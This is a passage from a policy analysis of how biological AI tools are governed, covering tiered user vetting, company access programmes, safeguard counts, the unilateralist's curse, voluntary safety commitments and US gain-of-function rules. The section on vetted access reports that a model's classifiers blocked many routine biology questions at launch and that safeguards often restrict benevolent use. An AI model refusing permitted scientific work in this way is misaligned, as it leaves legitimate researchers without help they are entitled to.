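From level 3, the developer verifies identity more firmly, through a call or a government ID. It also looks for signs that the applicant is part of the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances or an employer whose work is relevant. The applicant completes training on preventing misuse, if any is available. At level 4, the developer also verifies the project by asking for a grant or other funding document, checking that the institution supports or oversees the work, or contacting a second person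 there who knows the plans.

A licence sets out what users may do with a tool after they download it. Users of a level 2 tool may share it only with people who would pass the same checks. Users of level 3 and 4 tools may not share them at all, and Carter and Butchello suggest having these users sign the licence instead of ticking a box. They also mention keeping the model weights on protected servers that block copying, similar to a trusted research environment.

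### One applicant

Suppose the university laboratory trains a model on its table of virus mutations to predict which variants will escape antibodies. This is pathogen property prediction, and the misuse scenarios for that category include identifying features that alter the immune response. The model is also trained on new experimental data. If the virus is a high-risk pathogen, the model comes close to the example for level 4, so the laboratory withholds the weights and offers an API.

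A virologist at a two-year-old vaccine company in Nairobi applies for an account with the laboratory. She wants to rank the variants circulating in East Africa before her team decides which ones a vaccine should target. Her email address passes the automatic check, but the laboratory has never heard of her company, so someone reads its website. She shows her passport on a video call. She has published little, so the laboratory relies on her conference talks and the company's stated mission as evidence that she works in science. It finds her reason plausible and opens the account. It can then see how many requests she sends and whether they fit the purpose she gave.

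Six months later, she wants to train the model further on her company's unpublished measurements. Some APIs allow this without exposing the weights. If this one doesn't, she has to apply to download the model. A good reason was enough before, but now she also has to send the grant agreement, name a colleague who can confirm the project, and sign a licence that forbids her to pass the model on.

If the laboratory's model had designed gene-therapy viruses and been at level 3, she could have used the API after the basic check of her email and affiliation, without the video call.

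The outcome of an application depends heavily on who reviews it. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to disadvantage people at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a human to weigh the evidence instead of an automatic filter. But human reviewers can also be too generous, and a scientist with a real job, a real grant and bad intentions could pass every check. Suppliers of synthetic DNA go further with their riskiest orders, often asking for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer.

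The laboratory also has to pay for servers, legal advice on the licence and someone to deal with applications after the student who built the system has left. Carter and Butchello think even the simple level 2 registration could be hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. They want funders to provide cheap or free hosting for developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms that could check users more consistently. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which finances vaccine development, has already committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools.

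A shared platform needs an operator that scientists trust. Interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that their labs had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures to run one. But some foreign scientists could find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. One interviewee also said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves because they feared their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

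### Vetted access at the AI companies

Companies can more easily afford such checks, and some already give certain users more access than others. Carter and Butchello note that Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 but offers the weights only to people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Evolutionary Scale offers ESM3 through an API and makes a smaller version openly available for academic research. Both commercial interests and security concerns shape these decisions, so the restrictions do not necessarily match the biological risk.

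The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) says that leading developers of general-purpose models have committed to researching, implementing, validating and sharing safeguards against biological misuse. OODA Loop's *All it will take is one screw-up* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are doing more work on biological risk testing and access controls. All three now restrict public use and give selected partners fuller access, though their programmes differ.

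OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, it is meant to help "trusted developers" build tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. The company argues that these capabilities must strengthen society's defences faster than they increase the risk. A user's purpose therefore matters a great deal, as it does at the upper levels of NTI's framework, but OpenAI decides which developers to trust.

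Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a biosecurity programme in Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) on 16 July. It aims to stop people misusing DeepMind's models and to help governments and scientists prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported that DeepMind had formed more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, biosecurity organisations and others. The programme includes wider collaboration as well as access to models.

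When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's classifiers blocked many routine biology questions, which shows why scientists want an access route for vetted users. Interviews in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that model safeguards often restrict benevolent use. The scan also found that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have made computational biology easier, because a researcher can describe an analysis in general terms and the agent writes and runs the code. Scientists who lack the right connections may not benefit from this as fully as equally honest ones whom a company has vetted.

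Anthropic's largest public commitment of this kind is to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer, which carried the government's description of the lab, lists the contributions as follows.

| Contributor | Commitment |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense |
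| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access to models and dedicated technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models |
| Basecamp Research, a UK company | Access to its biological AI models, and technical expertise |

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and will work with the government's health, animal health and defence laboratories. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes it as part of a wider British strategy of setting up institutions outside existing departments to study and use AI. A separate £65 million will go to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

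The companies are mostly contributing credits for their own products, so £100 million of credits probably costs OpenAI or Anthropic much less than £100 million. The credits could still be valuable to scientists who would otherwise run into the filters on public models. The lab's first tasks are detecting threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement doesn't give the lab power to decide who else may use a company's models, or to make a company withhold one.

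OpenAI has made a similar decision about computer security. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability under its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to the company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI set the threshold, judged that the model had crossed it, and decides who gets wider access. Because it hosts Astra, it can also tighten the safeguards again if something goes wrong.

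### How many models have any safeguard?

Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguards, such as data exclusion, risk evaluation, refusals or access controls. Epoch AI's second count, which uses citation data from February 2026, found a documented safeguard in 3.2% of 1,196 models released from about September 2024 onwards.

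The newer figure makes safeguards look more common in biology than they are because the database includes leading general-purpose models. Epoch AI found safeguards on 95% of those models and on only 1.4% of the rest. Based on its percentages, that 1.4% appears to be about 17 models, roughly six of which filtered their training data. Only 2.5% of all models had a formal risk assessment before release, and again most of these came from developers of general-purpose models.

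The two counts don't show whether practice is improving, because the 2025 database favoured recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact, while the later one includes many obscure models. Epoch AI used language models to extract the information from papers and checked every reported safeguard by hand, but it could have missed safeguards that the language models overlooked or that developers described elsewhere. It also didn't assess whether the safeguards worked.

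The low percentage of models with safeguards would be less worrying if the unprotected models were harmless. Nearly half the models in the database design proteins or small molecules, and many of these may need no safeguards. The Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025, has more information on the more dangerous models. Chan and colleagues cite its figures on openness. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives the total as 1,131 tools, slightly more than the number in Chan and colleagues' review.

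RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* examined 57 tools closely and rated 13 "Red", its highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need a follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the Red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old at the time of the assessment, so ratings from 2025 may already miss some of the most capable tools.

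*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues) notes that the index does not disclose which tools were assessed. This avoids giving a list of dangerous, freely available tools to people who would misuse them, but it also prevents outside scientists from challenging a rating. Epoch AI has similarly removed the safeguard details from its public database and gives them to researchers with a legitimate interest. RAND is developing a regularly updated successor to the index, with public summaries, fuller information for trusted government users, and a calculator that developers could use to rate their own tools.

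Counting only open weights would also understate how available these models are. Epoch AI found open weights for about 23% of the models in its newer database, but training data for 46% and the code to run the model for 58%. Carter and Butchello note that a technically competent user with a model's code, data and enough computing power can train an equivalent. Most biological models are small by current standards, so computing power is unlikely to be much of an obstacle for many of them. Only 3.8% of the models were available solely through an API, the arrangement that much of NTI's framework relies on.

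### The case for leaving it to developers

Low coverage makes it hard to rely on voluntary safeguards alone, but developers can act faster than a legislature. The protein designers went from a summit in October 2023 to a published text in March 2024, while the US government took more than fourteen months to replace its policy on dual-use research. The comparison is a little unfair because a non-binding text is easier to agree on. Still, Evo 2's developers could exclude viruses without waiting for officials to decide which ones mattered. If they had waited, the model might have been released with no exclusion.

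Developers also know details that a regulator would have to ask them for, such as what went into the training data, which predictions have been tested, and how poorly the model performs on organisms it has not seen. Risk levels in NTI's framework depend on such details. Most developers know much less about how an attacker would work, so Carter and Butchello want them to bring in biosecurity experts. A developer working alone could easily underestimate a model's risk or restrict a model that was never dangerous.

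A tiered system probably appeals to scientists most, in practical terms, because it can leave low-risk tools alone. Developers of level 1 tools don't have to register them and can publish everything under an ordinary open-source licence. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the upper levels than at the lower ones, and even among the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index, about half needed no immediate action. A developer who finds that a hosted tool is more dangerous than expected can move it up a level the same week, without waiting for a change in regulation.

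Developers mainly lack an incentive to add safeguards. A laboratory that hosts its model and checks its users takes on a permanent expense and may have to argue with its journal about openness. A laboratory that posts everything online meets the journal's requirements and can start on its next paper. Carter and Butchello propose subsidised hosting, which would narrow this difference, and they want funders and governments to add further incentives as managed access becomes more common.

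## When does voluntary restraint hold, and when does it fail?

Cheaper hosting would remove one reason to publish everything, but a field of well-meaning developers could still release a dangerous model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, whoever thinks most highly of it in effect decides for the group. A larger group is more likely to include someone who has badly underestimated the harm. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur even if nobody is selfish, because ordinary errors of judgement are enough.

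### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose N laboratories could each build and publish the same biological AI model. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but they don't know that. Each laboratory assesses the risk independently and has a probability p of wrongly judging the release safe and publishing. The chance that all N hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

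If p is 5%, a single laboratory publishes by mistake one time in 20. The chance that at least one does so is 22.6% with five equally reliable laboratories and 64.2% with 20. The 5% is only an illustration, and in practice p would depend on the model. Fewer people will misjudge an obviously disastrous release, so the curse is strongest where the harm is real but easy to miss.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently and that each acts on its own conclusion. The table shows what happens if either assumption changes, or if the laboratories become better informed.

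| Laboratories able to publish | Each decides alone (p = 5%) | Shared information cuts p to 1% | Judgements partly correlated | One reviewer decides for all (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% | 13.8% | 5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% | 34.6% | 5% |

Sharing information helps a great deal if it makes each laboratory less likely to make a mistake. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that disclosure may itself be dangerous. Laboratories can't fully discuss why a dataset is hazardous without telling one another what is in it. Also, people who have seen the same facts often still disagree.

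The column for correlated judgement shows the results if, half the time, all the laboratories rely on the same test and reach the same verdict, and otherwise they judge independently. This correlation makes it less likely that any laboratory publishes but more likely that all of them are wrong at once. If 20 laboratories trust the same inadequate benchmark, their agreement provides little more evidence than one laboratory's verdict.

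A single reviewer shared by all laboratories stops the risk of a harmful release from growing with the size of the field, even if that reviewer is no wiser than anyone else. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. A binding majority vote would do better still if the laboratories' errors are independent. With five laboratories that each err 5% of the time, a majority would vote for a harmful release in only about 0.1% of cases.

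The same arithmetic is a reason not to give too many people a veto. If a safe and useful model needs the consent of five committees, and each wrongly objects 5% of the time, at least one will block it in 22.6% of cases.

A careful developer can partly correct for the curse without consulting anybody. She can ask what it would mean if she alone thought the release was safe, and require stronger evidence before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which the true values of projects, and people's errors in estimating them, each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people can act, and to 1 if four can. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on similar grounds that the curse does not affect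 every kind of agent. But this correction requires a rough idea of how many others could act, and a laboratory seldom knows who else is training a similar model.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up an objection from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, despite opposition from their contemporaries. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures. They also suggest that past scholars deferred too much to authority, so a push towards acting alone did some good, whereas modern science gives prizes for being first.

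### One open release against many refusals

The unilateralist's curse matters most when nobody can reverse the action. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't, and their restraint did nothing to stop the rabbits from spreading.

Open weights work in a similar way. Once one developer has posted a model, 19 others can't stop an attacker by withholding theirs. Those 19 are still worse off for their caution, perhaps because a paper was rejected or because they spent money vetting users. Their restraint also has to last. N grows with every group that becomes able to train such a model or retrain an open one. Other scientists, for example, retrained Evo on the viral data its developers had left out.

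A developer can correct a mistake with a hosted model by tightening its filters or withdrawing the model. Bostrom and colleagues expect the unilateralist's curse to be milder when people can undo an action, although harm may occur before anyone notices. A user who fails one company's checks can also try a competitor with laxer ones, but that competitor can correct its mistake too.

Restrictions on a hosted model protect most while it is clearly better than any openly available model. Once people can freely download an equally capable model, the restrictions mainly inconvenience honest users.

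### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for biological and chemical dangers and to protect unreleased weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

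The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored above two-thirds. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) If a thief posts stolen weights publicly, the effect is the same as if the company had released them openly. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing had covered every type of risk named in the commitments.

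A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score badly by not disclosing it. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Most companies got full marks for watermarking, several of them because they made no audio or images.

It is also hard to tell how much the pledge changed companies' behavior. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The Forum's technical guidance may have helped its members, but companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

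Companies made a second round of promises at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, after which twelve published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have scored much higher by borrowing from each other's frameworks.

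Most companies scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many also hedged important promises with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken them.

These scores do not mean that companies behaved worse after Seoul, because the two studies measured different things. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote against a demanding ideal, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of action and gave credit for modest steps. Both studies are also becoming outdated. The evidence on the White House commitments stops in 2024, and Anthropic rewrote the top-scoring framework less than three months after Stelling and colleagues published their assessment.

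### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards a model would need at each one. The company pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause.

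From its second version onwards, the pledge included a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point to this escape clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. The company's main reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, it argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Developers in this position could all agree about the danger and still carry on, because each would lose by stopping alone. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which developers disagree about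 the danger.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, particularly in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. The political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had judged the highest grade of security for model weights "currently not possible".

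Anthropic kept its existing protections. It promised to maintain its classifiers and other safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, and to publish a risk report every three to six months. It said it would still delay a model above a very high capability threshold if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It would also do so if it had strong evidence that all competitors at or near that level had contained their own risks, and it had not yet matched them. Most of the stricter measures became recommendations for the whole industry.

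Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to be honest about that. They also note the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own compliance. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding, although Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

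The old policy did have some effect while it was easy to keep. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers for biological and chemical content, and says the stricter safeguards it activated in May 2025 were a reasonable burden. The company withdrew its pledge to pause before it had to choose between breaking the pledge and falling behind.

### The White House Accord

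The US government has since turned to voluntary promises again. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that Trump called the accord's approach corporate "self-policing". The one-page accord sets out four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team and an external auditor would each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board would oversee the arrangement.

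In December the companies and the administration agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies were to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date.

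Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments for having no mechanism to check what companies did, and the external auditors partly address this. But each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord established neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. One auditor could therefore pass a model that another would fail. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the company's own board, which would face no legal penalty under the Accord for ignoring it.

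The Accord also covers only six companies, while many of the biological AI models without safeguards come from small academic groups. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by leading laboratories the weakest in design. It includes them because they are what governs the most capable models in practice.

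### How a promise can acquire force

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that legislators often need something to copy. Companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they would follow them until regulation covered the same issues. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* counts those commitments among the existing building blocks for federal rules. Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks like its own helped inform laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, under which developers of the most advanced models publish such frameworks.

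California law can make a company's promises enforceable. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Because the company still writes the framework, the law may also give its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

Biologists have an older example of a pledge that held. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Stopping at the same time and expecting a short pause probably helped them keep the pledge. A promise to withhold a model's weights indefinitely while other groups publish theirs is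 much harder to keep.

Even without a law, others can impose consequences on a company or academic group that breaks a promise, though their influence on the two differs.

| Source of pressure | When it works on a company | When it works on an academic group |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Outsiders can see the breach, and the company needs the goodwill of recruits or regulators | Colleagues who judge its papers and grants disapprove of careless release |
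| Customers | Large buyers ask for safeguards and could take their business elsewhere | Seldom, because most users pay nothing |
| Insurers | The company needs cover, and the insurer can estimate the risk | The university's insurer asks about AI models and the university passes the demand on |
| Liability | A victim can trace the harm to the model, and the company has assets to lose | The university fears a lawsuit enough to supervise what its laboratories publish |

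Among the reasons voluntary restraint holds, reputation has the best evidence. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when it affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. This is a reason to keep publishing scores, despite their flaws. Reputational pressure works less well for promises about security, because a company can reasonably refuse to disclose the details.

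Customers can encourage or discourage voluntary safeguards. A hospital group or drug company may want proof that a model is safe, but a scientist whose ordinary questions keep triggering a filter may move to a competitor with a weaker one. Suppliers of synthetic DNA face a similar problem when careful screening makes their orders slower or more expensive than a competitor's.

Insurance and liability suit frequent, moderate losses better than a rare catastrophe. Insurers have no record of AI-assisted pandemics to use in setting a premium, and the damage from one could far exceed what any company could pay. Liability also weakens once a developer releases a model's weights, because without a host's logs, a victim may be unable to show which model the attacker used. If the victim can trace the harm, the developer's published pledge might help their case as evidence of what the developer considered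 reasonable care.

Journals probably have more influence over an academic group than customers or insurers do. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially prone to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped to counter the unilateralist's curse, even though the procedures had no legal status. Most journals now push biological AI developers towards openness. They could encourage restraint by accepting managed access as sufficient for publication, but they would need to do so together, or authors could take their papers elsewhere. Even then, a journal's rules apply only from submission, and the laboratory with the mutation table could have posted it online months earlier.

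## What can funders require, and whom do they miss?

A funder can step in much earlier than a journal because it sets terms before an experiment begins, when there are no results to post and no model to release. American biologists have worked under such terms for half a century, and the earliest grew out of a promise scientists made to one another.

### From Asilomar to a condition of funding

The scientists who ended the recombinant DNA moratorium at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed that most experiments could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. Nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored this agreement until 1976, when NIH, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on the same principle and made compliance a condition of its funding. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), those guidelines established the biosafety framework for much of today's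 research.

The guidelines leave most decisions to an Institutional Biosafety Committee at each university or research institute. A scientist tells the committee which organisms she will use, how she plans to change their genes and how she will contain them. For riskier work, she must wait for its approval. A committee cannot lower a project's containment level without NIH's consent (NIH, 2026). The institution must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. It must also post the minutes of committee meetings held since June 2025 (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025).

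The NIH guidelines cover recombinant DNA work at any institution that NIH supports, even when a company or charity pays for the project. A company that takes no NIH money does not have to follow them. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, but NIH had no power to do the same for the country.

In August 2026 NIH published a draft replacement, on which it is taking comments until 19 October. The main changes are as follows.

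| | Current guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms (except plants), natural agents that cause human disease, toxins and prions |
| Low-risk projects | No member may approve a project on the committee's behalf | One member or a small group may approve certain kinds of project |
| Proof of compliance | The institution registers its committee and updates NIH every year | The institution signs an assurance that NIH must approve and that lasts four years |
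| Incident reports | The public can request them under freedom of information law | The institution posts all of them online, including minor ones that NIH never receives |

The draft would cover laboratories that grow dangerous natural viruses without altering them, but not institutions that take no NIH money. NIH is asking for ideas on how to encourage those institutions to comply voluntarily. The draft also applies only to research "in laboratory settings", so it would seem not to cover a group that trains a model on the results of someone else's experiments.

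### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

Biosafety committees deal mainly with accidents. Federal officials added rules on dual-use research and potential pandemic pathogens in 2012, 2014 and 2017, then combined them in the 2024 policy. A July 2026 federal policy replaces all four. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy could apply to work with any biological agent, whereas the older rules relied mainly on lists.

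Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven listed outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which hosts it infects, enabling it to defeat immunity, resist treatment or escape detection, and recreating an extinct agent. The harm condition keeps a lot of ordinary work out of the ban. For instance, the phages that King and colleagues designed could overcome resistant bacteria, but it is hard to see how they would damage public health or the economy.

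Serious harm can include an "information hazard", meaning danger from the spread of knowledge. A committee reviewing the mutation experiment could therefore consider what would happen if the table became public, as well as if a virus escaped. It should also weigh any contribution the work makes to vaccines and treatments.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) described the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such research. Agencies may still fund borderline work after a review. Work is borderline if experts would expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

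The reviewers mainly check that the project, after any changes, stays outside the definition of dangerous research. For example, the laboratory with the mutation table might replace the live virus with a harmless particle that carries only one of the virus's proteins. This would make the experiment much safer, but the table could still be almost as useful for training a model.

Federal agencies must jointly set up an independent body to review borderline projects. Its members will include specialists in microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. AI expertise is not required, although the body can add other fields. The body makes recommendations to the funding agency, which makes the decision. Officials can ask for a review within 30 days if the potential benefits exceed the risks and either an emergency has been declared or the work is critical to national security.

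Before an agency can fund anything, the university must attest that it has checked the lead scientist's written attestation, and a designated university official must certify that the application is truthful. The federal review body may audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their work raises no concern, but it could also audit none.

The duty continues after the award. If the work unexpectedly begins to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the university and the funder within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report it can lose funding, just as if they had broken the terms deliberately.

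Much depends on guidance that agencies have yet to write. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) gives their deadline as 17 November 2026. Projects that NIH flagged under the 2025 executive order remain on hold, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH will start processing them once the guidance and the review body exist.

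In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the coverage of borderline cases because no list can anticipate everything biologists will do. His argument is reasonable, especially if models begin to propose organisms that nobody has listed. But a scientist can look up a virus on a list in a minute, whereas she and her committee could argue for weeks over whether a likelihood is trivial. Cautious universities may send far more projects for review than the policy's drafters intended.

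### Research done entirely on a computer

The policy applies to proposals to make or modify a dangerous agent, even if the design came from a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, which may include building models and using them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or individual on the government's list.

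A federally funded group could therefore train a model, design a virus with it and publish both without breaching the prohibition. A second federally funded group that proposed to make the virus would have to go through the review, but a laboratory using its own money would not.

Universities may still have to review computational projects, because they must evaluate all their life-science research against the definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics as life science. However, the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers only research "with a biological agent", and a committee could reasonably conclude that a computer file isn't one. The agencies' guidance could settle this.

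The exception for listed entities depends on who takes part, regardless of what they are designing. A harmless model of crop proteins could lose its federal funding because a collaborator works in a listed country, while an American team could build a model of how viruses escape immunity and keep its funding.

The policy also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to convene an interagency group on AI and biology. The group's only stated job is to "monitor advancements", including in silico research. It has no deadline, no duty to publish and no power over grants. Its findings could inform OSTP's review of the policy, which must take place at least every four years and consider new technological risks. OSTP could extend the rules to some computational work then, or sooner, without asking Congress.

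### How a false certification becomes a legal claim

A scientist who breaks the terms of a grant normally has a dispute with her funder. But under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly obtains public money by deception can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so an official who signs every certificate without reading it is also at risk.

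A university's false statement that it complies with the policy leads to liability only if someone knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and if compliance was material, meaning that it could have influenced the decision to pay. The new grant terms require the university to confirm in advance that compliance is material. This helps the government but doesn't guarantee that it will win, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a requirement a condition of payment is not enough by itself to make it material. Courts also look at what the government does in practice, so if agencies knowingly keep paying universities that break the policy, the clause will be much weaker evidence of materiality.

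Proving that a certification was false could also be difficult. Two virologists might disagree about whether an experiment has a non-trivial chance of making a virus more dangerous, and an honest misjudgement is not fraud. It would be much easier to prove that a university certified a review that never took place.

The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false can therefore go to court even if the funder would prefer to avoid a scandal. This is useful because funders rely heavily on what grantees tell them. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that private people cannot use the Act to sue states, and many public universities count as part of a state.

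### The same experiment at a university and a company

In a hypothetical case, a private university receives $80 million a year in federal life-science funding, including a $2 million grant for the experiment on virus mutations. The lead scientist expects some variants to escape immunity from vaccines and to be dangerous if they spread, but she attests that the project raises no concern. The responsible official certifies the application without looking at it. A company with no federal grants runs the same experiment with its investors' money. The table shows what each could face under the July 2026 policy and the False Claims Act.

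| | University | Company with no federal grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | Written attestation, certification and, if the scientist answers honestly, a review | No duty, although the policy encourages equivalent oversight |
| Funding for the project | Could lose the $2 million grant | Investors decide |
| Other funding | Up to five years' exclusion from federal life-science money, worth $400 million at the current rate | May find it harder to win federal grants or contracts later |
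| False Claims Act | Up to $6 million if a court treats the whole grant as the loss, plus penalties | No exposure, because it certified nothing to obtain federal money |

These are the most severe penalties, and the policy lets agencies impose lesser ones. Excluding a whole university for five years would also end much medical research unrelated to viruses. Agencies will probably be reluctant to do that, and universities know it. A smaller penalty that agencies used regularly might deter more.

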